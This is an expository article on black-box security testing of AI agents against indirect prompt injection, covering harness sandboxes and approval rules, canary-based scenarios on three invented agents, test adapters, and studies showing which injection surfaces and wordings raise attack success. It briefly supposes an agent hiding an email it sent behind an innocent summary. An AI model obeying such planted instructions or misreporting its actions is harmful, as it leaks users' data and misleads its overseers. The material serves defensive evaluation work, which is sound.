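# Black-box security testing of AI agents built on different stacks

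## What is tested: models, harnesses and stacks

Black-box security testing of AI agents measures how well an agent withstands attack. The tester gives the agent tasks and hostile input and records what it does. An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools over several steps, for instance by editing code, sending email or looking up a customer's order. In a black-box test, the tester uses only the agent's inputs, outputs and effects on its surroundings, not the model's weights, the source code or the model's private reasoning. The method therefore suits comparisons between agents that have little in common internally. A coding tool on a laptop and a support bot on someone else's server may share no code, but a tester can give each a task and check what it does.

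Most of the published evidence concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in data that the agent reads while doing its user's task. Why this attack works and what a test of it measures depend on how the agent runs.

### How an agent runs

A language model by itself only produces text. Another program has to send it a request, read the reply, carry out any action the reply specifies and send back the result. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this program a "harness", while some papers call it a "scaffold". *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness includes all code, settings and control logic outside the model. Anthropic likewise describes Claude Code, its coding product, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The term is still new, and *Towards Portable Specification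 of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) notes that it has no settled definition.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, handles a request. The harness combines the user's request, its standing instructions and a description of the available tools into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists a directory. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a closing message and control passes back to the user.

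The model proposes actions and the harness carries them out. Joshi calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision", and the harness may refuse it or stop and ask a person. An agent's output also includes more than its closing message. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main product is often the files it has changed. A tester who reads only the message can miss an attack, because an agent can report that it summarised a document and leave out the email it also sent.

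An agent's stack is the combination of model, harness, framework and hosting it runs on. Two agents may share a model and differ in everything else. Since the harness alone can change a model's scores severalfold, a test result applies to the whole stack.

### The parts of a harness that bear on security

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, based mainly on coding agents. Several of these components determine how much damage an attack can do.

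An agent's tools limit what an attacker can make it do. An assistant with no means of sending anything cannot leak a file, whatever instructions it receives. Many agents also use tools from outside suppliers, connected through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the harness's own protections may not cover these tools. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers the shell tool Codex provides, while MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

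Permission rules determine which tool calls may go ahead, and approval rules determine when the harness must stop and ask first. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex in its usual preset edits files in the working directory freely but asks before it edits elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. Codex can send these requests to a reviewer agent instead of a person, and Claude Code has an "auto" mode in which a classifier reviews most actions. In either setting, the result of a security test also depends on a second model.

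Permission checks look at a command before it runs, whereas a sandbox works at a lower level, with the operating system enforcing it on the running process. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the boundary therefore holds even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. However, Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start, and its default read policy still lets those commands open credential files. If the machine lacks a package that the sandbox needs, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, so two testers with the same version and settings file may be testing different boundaries.

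Gertler and colleagues distinguish permissions from sandboxing because either can fail without the other. A process can delete work without authority while its sandbox is intact, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has already escaped its sandbox.

Memory and instruction files are text that the harness loads into the prompt. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code starts each session by loading up to 200 lines or 25KB of notes from earlier sessions, and it also reads the project's instruction file. Instruction files guide the model but can't force it to comply. They can also carry an attack, since whoever sent the repository may have written them. Unless testers clear the memory between trials, one trial can affect the next.

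Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* says that the harness becomes the security boundary when no person checks each step. Elad Meged of Novee Security, who attacked three vendors' coding agents, told the outlet that in every case the actual vulnerability was in the harness's trust decisions.

A test result therefore applies to a system under test, meaning the exact agent, version and configuration, which a product name alone does not identify. For example, auto mode is Claude Code's built-in default at the start of an interactive terminal session from version 2.1.283, but in earlier versions it was the default only on certain subscription plans. Users can also switch to another mode. If a result is reported for "Claude Code" without the version or mode, readers cannot tell whether a classifier reviewed the agent's actions.

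### Three invented agents

The three agents below are inventions, made to differ in the ways that cause trouble for a common test.

| | A: terminal coding agent | B: email assistant | C: support bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Fixes bugs and runs tests in a repository | Reads, summarises and sends mail for an office worker | Answers an online shop's customers |
| Stack | Commercial harness and model from one vendor, on the user's machine | A company's own code on an open framework, with a rented model | No-code platform, undisclosed model, reachable only over HTTP |
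| Tools | Files, shell, web search | Inbox, contacts, outgoing mail | Help pages, order lookup, email to customers |
| Approval | Asks before using the network | None, unless the builder adds a list of allowed recipients | None that a customer can see |
| Where an attacker's text can enter | Repository files, web pages, tool results | Incoming mail and attachments | Help pages, order notes |
| What an outsider can observe | Terminal output, changed files, network traffic | Replies, mailbox contents, outgoing mail | Replies, response times, email that reaches a test account |

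A is the easiest to watch because the tester owns the machine. It might also log its own steps. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's disk. Codex can export its approval decisions and tool results, but the export is off by default. Even a full log can have gaps, since Codex receives some of the model's reasoning from the server in encrypted form, which the user cannot read.

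With B, what a tester can see depends a good deal on the builder. Someone who has the code can log anything, while an outsider with a test mailbox sees only incoming and outgoing mail. With C, the tester sends text and gets text back. If C looked up another customer's order and left it out of the reply, the tester could not detect the lookup from outside.

### Prompt injection and the scenario

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the agent's user and types hostile instructions to it. In indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent and the attacker never addresses the agent. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has no direct access to the agent but controls something it will read, such as a website, a document, a code repository or the response of an outside tool. Each of these sources is an injection surface.

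The attack works because of the single prompt that Bolin describes. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the attack to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Current agents generally combine the developer's instructions and the task material into one input, so the model may follow an instruction contained in an email. CAISI calls this agent hijacking.

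For example, B's user asks for a summary of today's five unread emails (the user task). One of the emails comes from an attacker who wants B to send a random string to an address the user never authorised (the attacker goal). The string is a canary, a unique harmless marker whose appearance in a forbidden place proves that an action happened. The attacker's own email supplies the string, so no secret leaves the mailbox.

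B's model first requests the unread mail. The harness fetches it, and the attacker's text enters the prompt along with the other four messages. The model may then write the summary, or it may request an outgoing email containing the canary. If it requests the email, the harness either sends it or, if the builder has added a list of allowed recipients, refuses. The tester runs the mail server and checks whether the canary reached the unauthorised address. A summary that quotes the canary does not count, because the canary is allowed to appear on the user's own screen. If nothing arrives, the model may have ignored the text, the harness may have blocked the email, or B may have broken down before it opened that message, and the tester cannot tell which from the mail server alone.

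A scenario consists of one user task, one attacker goal and one place for the attack, in a fixed starting environment. CAISI uses the scenario as the basic unit of its evaluation, but calls the attacker goal an "injection task". *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition that used 41 scenarios with nearly the same structure (18 for agents that use specialised tools, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents that operate a computer), each with detailed success criteria. Those criteria need as much care as the attack. In B's case, the testers have to decide beforehand whether an unsent draft containing the canary counts as a successful attack.

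### How a security test differs from a capability benchmark

A capability benchmark might give A 50 bugs (an invented number) and count how many it fixes. One outcome per task is enough because nobody is working against the agent. A security test needs to record both whether the agent completed the user task and whether the attacker reached the goal. If testers counted only leaks, an agent that crashed whenever it received a hostile email would score very well, because it would never send the canary. Testers therefore also report utility under attack, the share of user tasks that the agent completes while under attack.

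The attacks used in a test also become outdated. CAISI warns that a new system may resist the attacks used in earlier evaluations while real attackers probe its particular weaknesses. An agent that scores well on an old set of bugs can at least fix those bugs, but resistance to an old set of attacks may show little about resistance to new ones.

The main figure is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by a stated denominator, such as the number of attempts or scenarios.

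### How much a tester can see

With documentation only, a tester reads what B's builder has written about B and runs nothing, so the tester can't verify a claim such as "B never writes to strangers". Black-box access allows the tester to run the canary scenario and watch the mail server. Grey-box access adds a trace, a record of the agent's steps such as its tool calls and their results. The trace can answer some questions that the mail server can't, for example by showing that the model requested the email and the harness blocked it. White-box access adds everything else, including the harness code and the model's weights and internal activations.

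Other writers define these levels of access differently. For Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, grey-box access means a limited view into the model, such as some of its activations or its sampling probabilities. They classify access to source code and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also reserves grey-box for partial access to the model, and its black-box level sometimes includes the model's written reasoning. By contrast, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, define grey-box access as having logs, prompts and tool-call traces but not the weights, and Zhang and colleagues call their method grey-box because it records the sequence of tools that an agent invokes.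 The definitions probably differ because some of these papers study models and others study agents. A model's internals are its neural network, while an agent's also include the harness, so access to the trace is a more useful dividing line for agents.

Testers can often inspect some parts of an agent but not others. For example, OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, so an outsider can study that harness but not the internals of the hosted model behind it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer their access levels only as a rough shorthand.

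Testers often have only black-box access, partly because of commercial secrecy. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies growing more restrictive about their data and model architectures as competition increases. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide how much access outsiders get, and it often amounts to querying an API.

Hosting is another obstacle. The cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages, and C runs on a platform where even the shop that pays for it may be unable to install a recorder. Harnesses also change with frequent releases, and a provider can update the model behind an unchanged address without notice. A study of last month's code may therefore describe a system that no longer exists, whereas a tester can repeat a black-box test on the current one.

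Some testers choose to use only black-box evidence. The builder of B could supply full traces, but the owner of C could not. A comparison that used traces for B alone would detect attempts in B that it would miss in C. Whether black-box evidence is enough for an audit is disputed (Casper and colleagues argue that it is not), but it is the only kind that A, B and C can all provide.

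## One test interface for unlike agents

Testing agents built on different stacks in the same way requires two connections. The first connects the tester to the agent and carries the task in and the answer out. The second connects the agent to its environment, meaning the files, tools, websites and accounts it reads and changes. A common protocol has to standardise both, because an indirect prompt injection reaches the agent from its environment and usually does its damage there too.

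With only the first connection to B, a tester could ask for a summary of the unread mail and read the result, but could not put a hostile email in the inbox or see whether B sent the canary to a stranger. The tester could paste the hostile email into the request, but B may treat text in the user's own message differently from an email it fetched itself.

Existing benchmarks are hard to reuse for this because each is built for a certain kind of agent. ICLR Blogposts' *Ready For General Agents?* compares several of them. Tau-Bench, which tests customer service, requires an agent that exchanges messages with a user, WebArena requires one that works in a browser, and Terminal-Bench requires one that works in a Linux terminal. Some key instructions in Tau-Bench appear only in the prompt of the benchmark's own reference agent. That would be a serious gap in a security test. If a rule against emailing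 strangers appeared only in one agent's prompt, the tester would be grading every other agent on a rule it had never received.

### Designs that standardise the task message

The lightest design is the Remote Agent Integration Protocol (RAIP), from *A Protocol-Driven Platform for Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of LLM Agents*. The agent must provide two endpoints, which are web addresses that accept requests. A call to /info returns the data formats the agent uses, and a call to /invoke runs a task. A separate layer, TaskConfig, builds each agent's input from a template and extracts the answer from the response with JMESPath, a query language for structured data. If B returns its answer in a field called "summary" and C in one called "reply" (invented names), the tester changes a line of configuration and keeps the same dataset and scoring.

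RAIP's small published trial used a Course Advisor task with 30 examples to compare two ways of building the agent, one based on function calls and one on a workflow graph. According to the RAIP paper, agents could be swapped without changing the data or the scoring, which is the protocol's main purpose. However, neither endpoint lets a tester place a file or inspect a mailbox, so RAIP provides only part of what an injection test needs.

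In another design, the tester is also an agent. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents use PETSc, a large library for numerical computing. An evaluator agent sends the tested agent a problem in plain language over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. The tested agent returns source files and details such as command-line arguments, and the evaluator compiles, runs and scores the code in a sandbox. The two agents can run on different machines or behind firewalls, and the tested agent only has to support A2A.

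The evaluator in this benchmark uses its own MCP tools to compile and run code. The tested agent receives a message and returns files, and the evaluator doesn't see what the agent read or ran in between. This is enough for judging the code, but in an injection test, the tester could put the attack only in the message.

C's customers can't add an endpoint or install A2A, so C needs a design that requires only chat. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's open-source attack-testing framework. Its basic operation sends one message and returns one reply. Code called an adapter connects each agent to this common interface. The agent can run on Dify or Coze, two platforms for building agents, or accept messages through a plain HTTP address, a WebSocket connection (which stays open for messages in both directions) or a standard model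 API. The same attack procedures then work on all these agents.

The framework can test unlike agents because it relies only on dialogue, but this limits its test for indirect injection. The attacking agent simulates outside content within the chat message, by asking C to summarize a "document" and pasting in text that contains a planted instruction. It doesn't change C's help pages or order notes. If C obeys the instruction, the tester learns that C follows instructions in pasted text, which is some evidence that it would also follow them in fetched text. If C ignores it, the tester still knows little about what C would do with an order note containing a malicious instruction.

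### Running the agent in a workspace

A terminal agent such as A needs no network interface. JFrog's *Keep your Agents Under Control with agent-belt* (2026) describes an open-source tool that launches and supervises a coding agent's ordinary command-line program as a subprocess. The agent runs in a real workspace with the user's login and MCP servers already in place. The tool has built-in support for seven agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and applies the same scenarios and scoring to each.

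In this design the tester owns the workspace and can prepare the files beforehand and inspect the changes afterwards, which covers much of the second connection. In JFrog's example, the scenario lists the one file that the agent may modify, and a change to any other file counts as a failure. JFrog built agent-belt to catch faulty behaviour after updates, and its post reports no measured results, but the same setup would work well for an injection test on A. The tester would put the attack in a repository file and add a log of network traffic. The agent only has to run without a person at the keyboard, which affects its approval rules.

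### Designs that supply the environment

Some platforms standardise the environment instead. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) offers more than 50 simulated environments in 14 domains, with built-in places for attacks. Agents reach the environments as MCP tools, and the platform supports agents built with OpenAI's, Google's and LangChain's frameworks as well as Claude Code and OpenClaw. On such a platform, B could work on a simulated mailbox that the tester fills and inspects. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar layout for ordinary tasks. Each benchmark environment sits behind its own MCP server, and one host gives the agent a single list of tools.

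An agent can use such an environment only if it accepts outside tools, and agents support MCP to different degrees. The protocol offers tools, resources (data for the agent to read) and prompts (templates). All five agents and frameworks listed in ICLR Blogposts supported MCP tools at the time, but only Claude Code supported resources and only OpenAI's Agents SDK supported prompts. If a tester had hidden an attack in an MCP resource, it would have reached only Claude Code, and the other four would have appeared to resist an attack they never received.

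NVIDIA's *Drive a Remote Agent* gives the tester even more control. The agent runs as its own web service, which receives the conversation so far with each call and returns the agent's next action. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym software runs the loop and executes the environment's tools, so the tester sees every request the agent makes to those tools. But an agent's harness normally does both. If A ran this way, its own sandbox and approval prompts might never be used, and the result would apply more to A's model and prompts than to the product a customer buys.

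### A protocol between protocols

Existing standards could cover both connections. *Position: Agent Evaluation Should Be Agentified*, a paper at ICML 2026, proposes A2A for managing tasks and MCP for access to tools. B's builder could probably add both standards, but C's customers couldn't add either.

ICLR Blogposts caution against settling on any single protocol so early, partly because an evaluation should be able to test the protocol itself. They also argue that an agent forced through an unfamiliar interface may perform worse than it does in normal use. Their example is Claude Code under Harbor, a framework that evaluates agents through a command line. This example supports the argument only weakly, since Claude Code also runs shell commands in normal use. ICLR Blogposts propose a "meta-protocol" that fixes how to represent tasks, actions, observations, documentation and the end of a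 run, while each agent keeps its own way of communicating.

*General Agent Evaluation*, also from ICML 2026, puts a similar idea into practice with a unifying protocol that bridges the formats benchmarks and agents already use. According to Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, the study wrapped the agents' original implementations without customising them to solve the tasks in each environment. It covered every combination of five agent architectures, five models and six benchmarks, 150 in all. The architectures included tool-calling, MCP, code-generating and command-line agents, and the benchmarks ranged from software engineering to customer service.

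The agents adapted to every domain without special preparation. Changing the architecture while keeping the same model shifted results by up to 12 percentage points, though the choice of model mattered more overall. Architectures also had characteristic failures that weren't visible in the total scores, and the open-weight models' performance repeatedly collapsed with particular architectures or on particular benchmarks.

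This is good evidence that one interface can work for quite different agents and tasks. However, the study measured task performance without an attacker. Each architecture also had its own wrapper, so some of the 12 points may be due to the wrappers.

Adopting a standard wouldn't remove the need for adapters either. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols and found good support for delivering and formatting messages but little for checking that both sides understand a request the same way. That checking ends up in prompts and wrappers. For example, a protocol can deliver the instruction "finish when the test passes" to A without specifying whether A may then tidy up other files.

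### One run, step by step

Each agent gets an invented scenario. A's user asks it to fix a failing test, and a repository file contains an instruction to send a canary to a web address. B's user asks for the usual summary, and one email contains an instruction to forward B's canary. C's user is a customer who asks about an order, and the order note contains an instruction to email a canary to an address the customer never gave. The tester owns all the receiving addresses. B's builder cooperates with the test, while C's supplier and the shop that uses the agent only permit it.

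| Step | A: terminal coding agent | B: email assistant | C: support bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record version and configuration | Program version, permission mode, settings and instruction files | Code and framework versions, model name, any recipient list | Date, web address and whatever the platform displays |
| Reset the environment | Fresh virtual machine, same repository, empty memory | Restored mailbox, empty sent folder | New chat and new test account only |
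| Place the attack | Repository file | Incoming email | Note on a test order; help pages are out of reach |
| Send the user task | Start the program with the request | Call B's code with the request | Send a chat message over HTTP |
| Limit time and cost | Stop the process | Stop the process and cap model spending | Stop waiting, while C may carry on |
| Capture final state and traffic | Changed files, network log | Stored and outgoing mail | Replies and the test mailboxes |
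| Score | Canary at the web address | Canary at the forbidden address | Canary at the forbidden address; hidden lookups unknown |
| Repeat | From a fresh machine | From the restored mailbox | From a new account, within rate limits |

**Recording.** In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) give each run a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's identity, the data, the adapter, the metrics and the run settings. Changing any of these changes the code. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) also recommends recording the exact version of the environment and of the task set. Arora and colleagues point out that runs with the same fingerprint can still produce different results. For C, the fingerprint would cover only the tester's side of the set-up, so it wouldn't change if the model were changed without notice.

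Even a setting the tester chose may not have taken effect. When a remote server may have ignored part of a request, Arora and colleagues' software records that possibility and caps the affected scores. A security tester who asks a hosted agent to run with a certain option could similarly mark the option as requested but unconfirmed.

**Resetting.** *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of expert-submitted tasks, gives every task three functions. The first declares the task and the computing power it needs, the second puts a virtual machine into a fixed starting state, and the third scores the output. The reference answers are in a folder on the machine that the agent can't see. The same layout would work for A, with the attack description and scoring rule in the hidden folder. For C, the tester can open a new account but can't clear the platform's memory or restore the shop's database,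 and may be unable to tell whether an earlier trial left something behind.

**Placing the attack.** The tester should check that the whole attack text reached the agent. A spam filter may remove B's hostile email, and the shop's order form may cut off a long note. A filter that is part of the system under test should stay on because it is a real defence, but the tester needs to know if it removed or changed the text. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a work-in-progress Internet-Draft, allows only controllable and reproducible outside inputs in standardised tests. Under that rule, A's web search would have to return pages that the tester had saved in advance. Rodionov's test framework cuts off the open web by running the agent in a container that can reach only the addresses its model service needs.

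The task's wording should stay the same across trials. The adapter should log exactly what it sends, including any text it adds, such as a reminder to answer in a certain format.

**Limiting time and cost.** A time limit stops an agent running on the tester's own machine, but C can keep running after the tester stops waiting. It might send the email ten minutes later, so the tester has to keep watching the mailbox after the deadline, for the same length of time in every trial.

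Projects disagree about how to count a run that hits the time limit. Han and colleagues' draft counts every test case without a timely response as a failure. JFrog groups timeouts with login errors, rate limits and unavailable models, and reports that group separately from agent failures. Under the draft's rule, a slow model provider lowers B's security score just as sending the canary would. But leaving out all timeouts could hide attacks, because an attack can send an agent into an endless loop. It seems best to record separately whether the run timed out and whether the agent sent the canary, and to decide before the test how each will count.

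**Capturing and scoring.** The tester captures the final state before anything cleans up the workspace, and an oracle decides whether the attack succeeded. Arora and colleagues leave a measurement unscored when the evidence for it is missing. This matters most for C, whose hidden lookups the tester can't detect. Recording "no attack" when that evidence is missing would make C look safer than A and B only because C is harder to observe.

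Agents vary from run to run, so the tester resets the agent and repeats the test. On a hosted agent, every message costs money and counts against a rate limit. AI-Infra-Guard sends at most one light probe for an attack that needs a capability the agent lacks, stops probing for a type of flaw once it has found one instance, and reports the total number of exchanges. Limiting probes this way makes sense when the aim is to find flaws, but it would distort an estimate of how often an attack works, because the number of attempts would depend on the results.

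For C, the recording and reset are incomplete, some injection surfaces are unavailable, the time limit doesn't stop the agent, and part of the outcome can't be observed. A comparison of all three agents can still use the scenarios that C supports, such as the order note with a canary email, but it can't fill the remaining cells with zeros.

### The adapter as part of the measuring instrument

An adapter determines which options the agent starts with, what text surrounds the task, how tools appear to the model, and when to retry or stop. All of these can change what the agent does.

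Approval prompts are the clearest security example. A asks for approval before it uses the network, but nobody is there to answer in an automated run. An adapter that approves every request removes a protection that A's users have. If it refuses them all, the canary can never leave, and A may also fail tasks that a user would have let it finish. In JFrog's example scenario, the second message starts the agent with an option that makes it accept file edits without asking. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent can draft a customer reply, but in a security test the option would belong with the version number in the description of the system under test.

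The way an adapter presents tools has a less obvious effect. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, October 2026) isolated it in a controlled study. For each environment, the model received the same list of permitted actions either as named MCP tools with structured arguments or as command-line text commands. In both cases, the software translated the model's reply into the same underlying action and used the same code to check and execute it. The model, starting state, public information, generation settings and interaction budget also stayed the same.

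The study covered six models in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). The researchers also ran each benchmark's native interface as a reference. A selection of the scores, in percent:

| Model and environment | Native | Command line | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, ALFWorld | 62.7 | 56.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, WebShop | 54.9 | 59.5 | 64.4 |
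| Gemini-2.5-Flash, ALFWorld | 67.2 | 56.7 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, ALFWorld | 97.0 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, ScienceWorld | 81.3 | 77.5 | 75.3 |

Qwen3-14B lost more than 36 points in ALFWorld when the same actions appeared as MCP tools instead of commands, but it did better with MCP in WebShop. So a tester can't correct for the interface by subtracting a fixed amount. The size of the effect also varied a good deal between models. DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the highest native score in all three environments, and its scores with the two interfaces never differed by more than 3.8 points. Four of the six models were Qwen3 models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the largest gaps may be weak evidence about the models in current commercial agents.

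To find where the differences came from, Shi and colleagues also kept the situation at a given step fixed and separately changed how the tools were described, what format the model had to reply in, and how results were returned. The reply format often mattered most. For Qwen3-32B in ALFWorld, changing it shifted the rate at which the model failed to express a valid action by 84.4 points. The effect of changing any one of the three also depended on the other two.

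Over whole runs, 1,889 of 2,004 matched pairs (94.3%) diverged, usually near the beginning and mostly because the model chose a different action. Some of this may be chance, since two runs over the same interface can also diverge. But similar scores don't imply similar behaviour. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 84.5 and 83.3 on WebShop with the two interfaces, and a tester who saw only those scores would have had no reason to suspect that the runs diverged.

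The study contained no attacks, so it doesn't show that the interface changes attack success rates, though it probably does sometimes. An injected instruction usually reaches the model inside a tool result, and the format of tool results differs between interfaces. An agent that struggles to write valid tool calls will also struggle to carry out the attacker's request, which would make it look more secure than it is.

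Text that an adapter adds to the prompt can also affect an agent's performance. Rodionov tested a Codex-based agent with and without a short instruction that encouraged it to stop and report when it had difficulty. A script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal and no advice on the task. Across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, the instruction raised the mean score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points. It helped in seven of eight comparisons on a maze benchmark and had small, mixed effects on Terminal-Bench.

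Adapters often contain this kind of text because the agent needs instructions on when a turn is over and what to do next. In an injection test, a reminder of the user's goal could plausibly work as a defence by returning the model to the original task just after it has read the attacker's text. The agent's real users would not have that protection.

### Checking that an adapter has not changed the agent

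The simplest check is to send the same user task through the same adapter, with a harmless file, email or order note in place of the hostile one. The agent should complete the task and the canary should not appear. If B can't summarise five ordinary emails through the adapter, the tester can't conclude anything from its resistance to a hostile one.

The next check compares the adapter with native use, as Shi and colleagues did with their reference runs. The tester runs the same version of the agent on the same tasks, but starts it the way a customer would, by typing the request in a terminal for A and using the company's own mail screen for B. Suppose A fixes 45 of 50 bugs when a person starts it and 31 of 50 through the adapter (invented numbers). Something in the adapter is probably lowering A's performance, and the tester should find it before running any attacks.

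C's native interface is the chat window on the shop's website. The tester can compare that window with the HTTP connection, but can't see whether both lead to the same configuration. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for scientific research agents, distinguishes closed agents that have an API from those that have only a user interface. With an API, outsiders can verify an agent's results but can't reproduce its method. Agents with only a user interface also lack programmatic access, so a tester would have to work through the screen.

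Task scores won't show that the adapter has switched off a protection. An adapter that approves every request may raise A's score, because A no longer has to wait. The tester therefore needs a harmless task that should trigger the protection. For A, this could be a request to download a public file. A should ask for permission, and the log should show both the question and the adapter's answer. For B, the tester could ask for an email to a harmless address that isn't on the list of allowed recipients, and confirm that the harness blocks it.

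Where traces exist, the tester can also compare the order of tool calls in native and adapted runs. This requires several native runs, because the tester has to know how much they vary before attributing a difference to the adapter. Running a few attack scenarios both with and without the adapter also helps, because an adapter could leave ordinary tasks unaffected and still change how the agent responds to hostile text. With only a handful of runs, the tester could still miss a fairly large adapter effect.

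## Giving different agents the same attack

A common interface lets a tester take A, B and C through the same steps, but the agents may still face different attacks. A reads repository files and B reads email, so text that could hijack one may not affect the other. "The same attack" can mean identical text, the same attacker goal, the same attacker with an equal budget, or the same real-world threat. Each definition supports a different comparison, and an agent that looks safer under one may look less safe under another.

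### Four meanings of "the same attack"

| Meaning | What stays the same | What may differ | What it can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every word of the injected instruction | Ideally nothing | Versions of one agent, or agents that read the same material |
| Same attacker goal | The harm, such as a canary reaching a forbidden address | Wording, surface and the tool the agent misuses | How often unlike agents do the same harm |
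| Same attacker, equal budget | The way of writing attacks, and the attacker's knowledge, feedback and resources | The final text | How hard each agent is to break |
| Same real-world threat | A kind of attacker, with a realistic motive and means | Everything else, including how easily the attacker reaches the agent | Which agent exposes its owner to more risk |

Identical text works poorly for A and B because they share no injection surface. The closest a tester can get is to save a document in A's repository and attach the same document to an email for B. The document's instruction must also name an action that both agents can take. A has no mail tool and B can't request a web page, so an instruction that requires either ability would make one agent look secure only because it lacks that ability. Identical text works much better for comparing A before and after an update, or for comparing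 A with another coding agent that reads the same repository.

To pursue the same goal against two agents, a tester might plant a file telling A to send the canary to a web address and an email telling B to forward it. The result then depends on how well the tester wrote each text. If the tester knows more about email fraud than about software, B will face the better attack. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) describes this problem for attacks that testers write or adapt by hand. The study compares ways of presenting untrusted text to a model, and it addresses the problem by running the same automated loop against each. An attacker model proposes a text, the testers score it on 20 fixed items, and the attacker model tries again. This makes the attacks only roughly equal in strength, since the attacker model may have its own biases.

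An equal-budget comparison applies the same idea to whole agents. The tester could run one attack-writing program against A and B, with 50 attempts per scenario and no feedback except whether the canary arrived. If the program broke B in 12 of 20 scenarios and A in 5 (all invented numbers), B would be easier for that program to break, though perhaps only because the program writes better emails than README files.

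Allowing the same number of attempts can also be unfair. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that an attempt takes more computing for some attackers than for others, so its main comparison gives every attacker the same amount of computing, including any one-time training. A similar problem arises between agents, because an attempt on A takes a fresh virtual machine and a whole coding session, while an attempt on B takes an email and a short summary.

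Suppose both agents face the same real-world threat, a stranger who wants confidential data. The stranger can email B as often as they like, and B sends mail without asking permission. The stranger can reach A only by getting text into a repository or web page that A will read, and A asks permission before it uses the network. These differences are part of the result of a threat comparison, so the comparison can't show whether A's model resists injected instructions better than B's. It could, however, help a company that runs both agents decide which to protect first.

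### What to fix and report

Several other conditions can change the result, whichever meaning the tester chooses. The tester should hold them constant where possible and report them in any case:

- The injection surface and the position within it. "At the end of the README" is more useful than "in the repository".
- The user's wording, which affected attack success on several coding agents in *Beyond the Payload* (2026).
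- Permissions, including how the adapter answered A's approval requests.
- What the attacker knows about the user's request, the agent's tools and its defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) argues that a realistic attacker plants one text that has to work for many different requests, so the attacker can't tailor it to each.
- The number of tries. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.
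- The feedback the attacker gets after each try. The attacker in *AutoDojo* learns only whether the attack succeeded. One that also reads A's trace has help that it could never get with C.

### Where the attack goes

*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the injection surface matters by placing the same text on different surfaces. Its simulated tasks cover coding, office workflow and general tool use (banking and travel, for example), with 36 surfaces in all. The text could go at the start, middle or end of each surface, and scripts checked whether the attack succeeded. Because an agent can't follow text it never reads, the study reports conditional ASR, the success rate among attacks that the agent read.

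In one comparison, using GPT-4o on the tool-use tasks, Guo and colleagues ranked the types of surface by how often attacks placed there had succeeded in a separate set of training cases. They then added the same text to the end of either a random surface or the highest-ranked surface available in each task. Using the highest-ranked surface raised conditional ASR from 25.6% to 34.7% in a test set with new attacker goals, and from 38.8% to 77.1% in one with new user tasks. The test sets contained only 30 and 24 pairs of user task and attacker goal, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the near doubling in the second set is a large effect.

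At the same high-ranked surfaces, text written by a trained attacker model raised the rates further, to 62.7% and 81.8%. The wording made a larger difference than the surface when the attacker goals were new, but a smaller one when the user tasks were new.

*GitInject* (2026) found a sharper difference between surfaces with a coding agent that runs automatically on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The researchers rewrote each of two attacks in ten ways. Every version succeeded when placed in the project's instruction file and failed when placed in the description of a proposed code change. This check covered only one model and one workflow, with a single run per version.

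The best surface for an attack depends on the agent, so choosing one surface for every agent doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to text in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was more vulnerable to text in shared documents and calendar entries. Gemini-3.1-Pro also opened the README and to-do files in under 5% of its coding runs, so attacks placed only there would rarely reach it.

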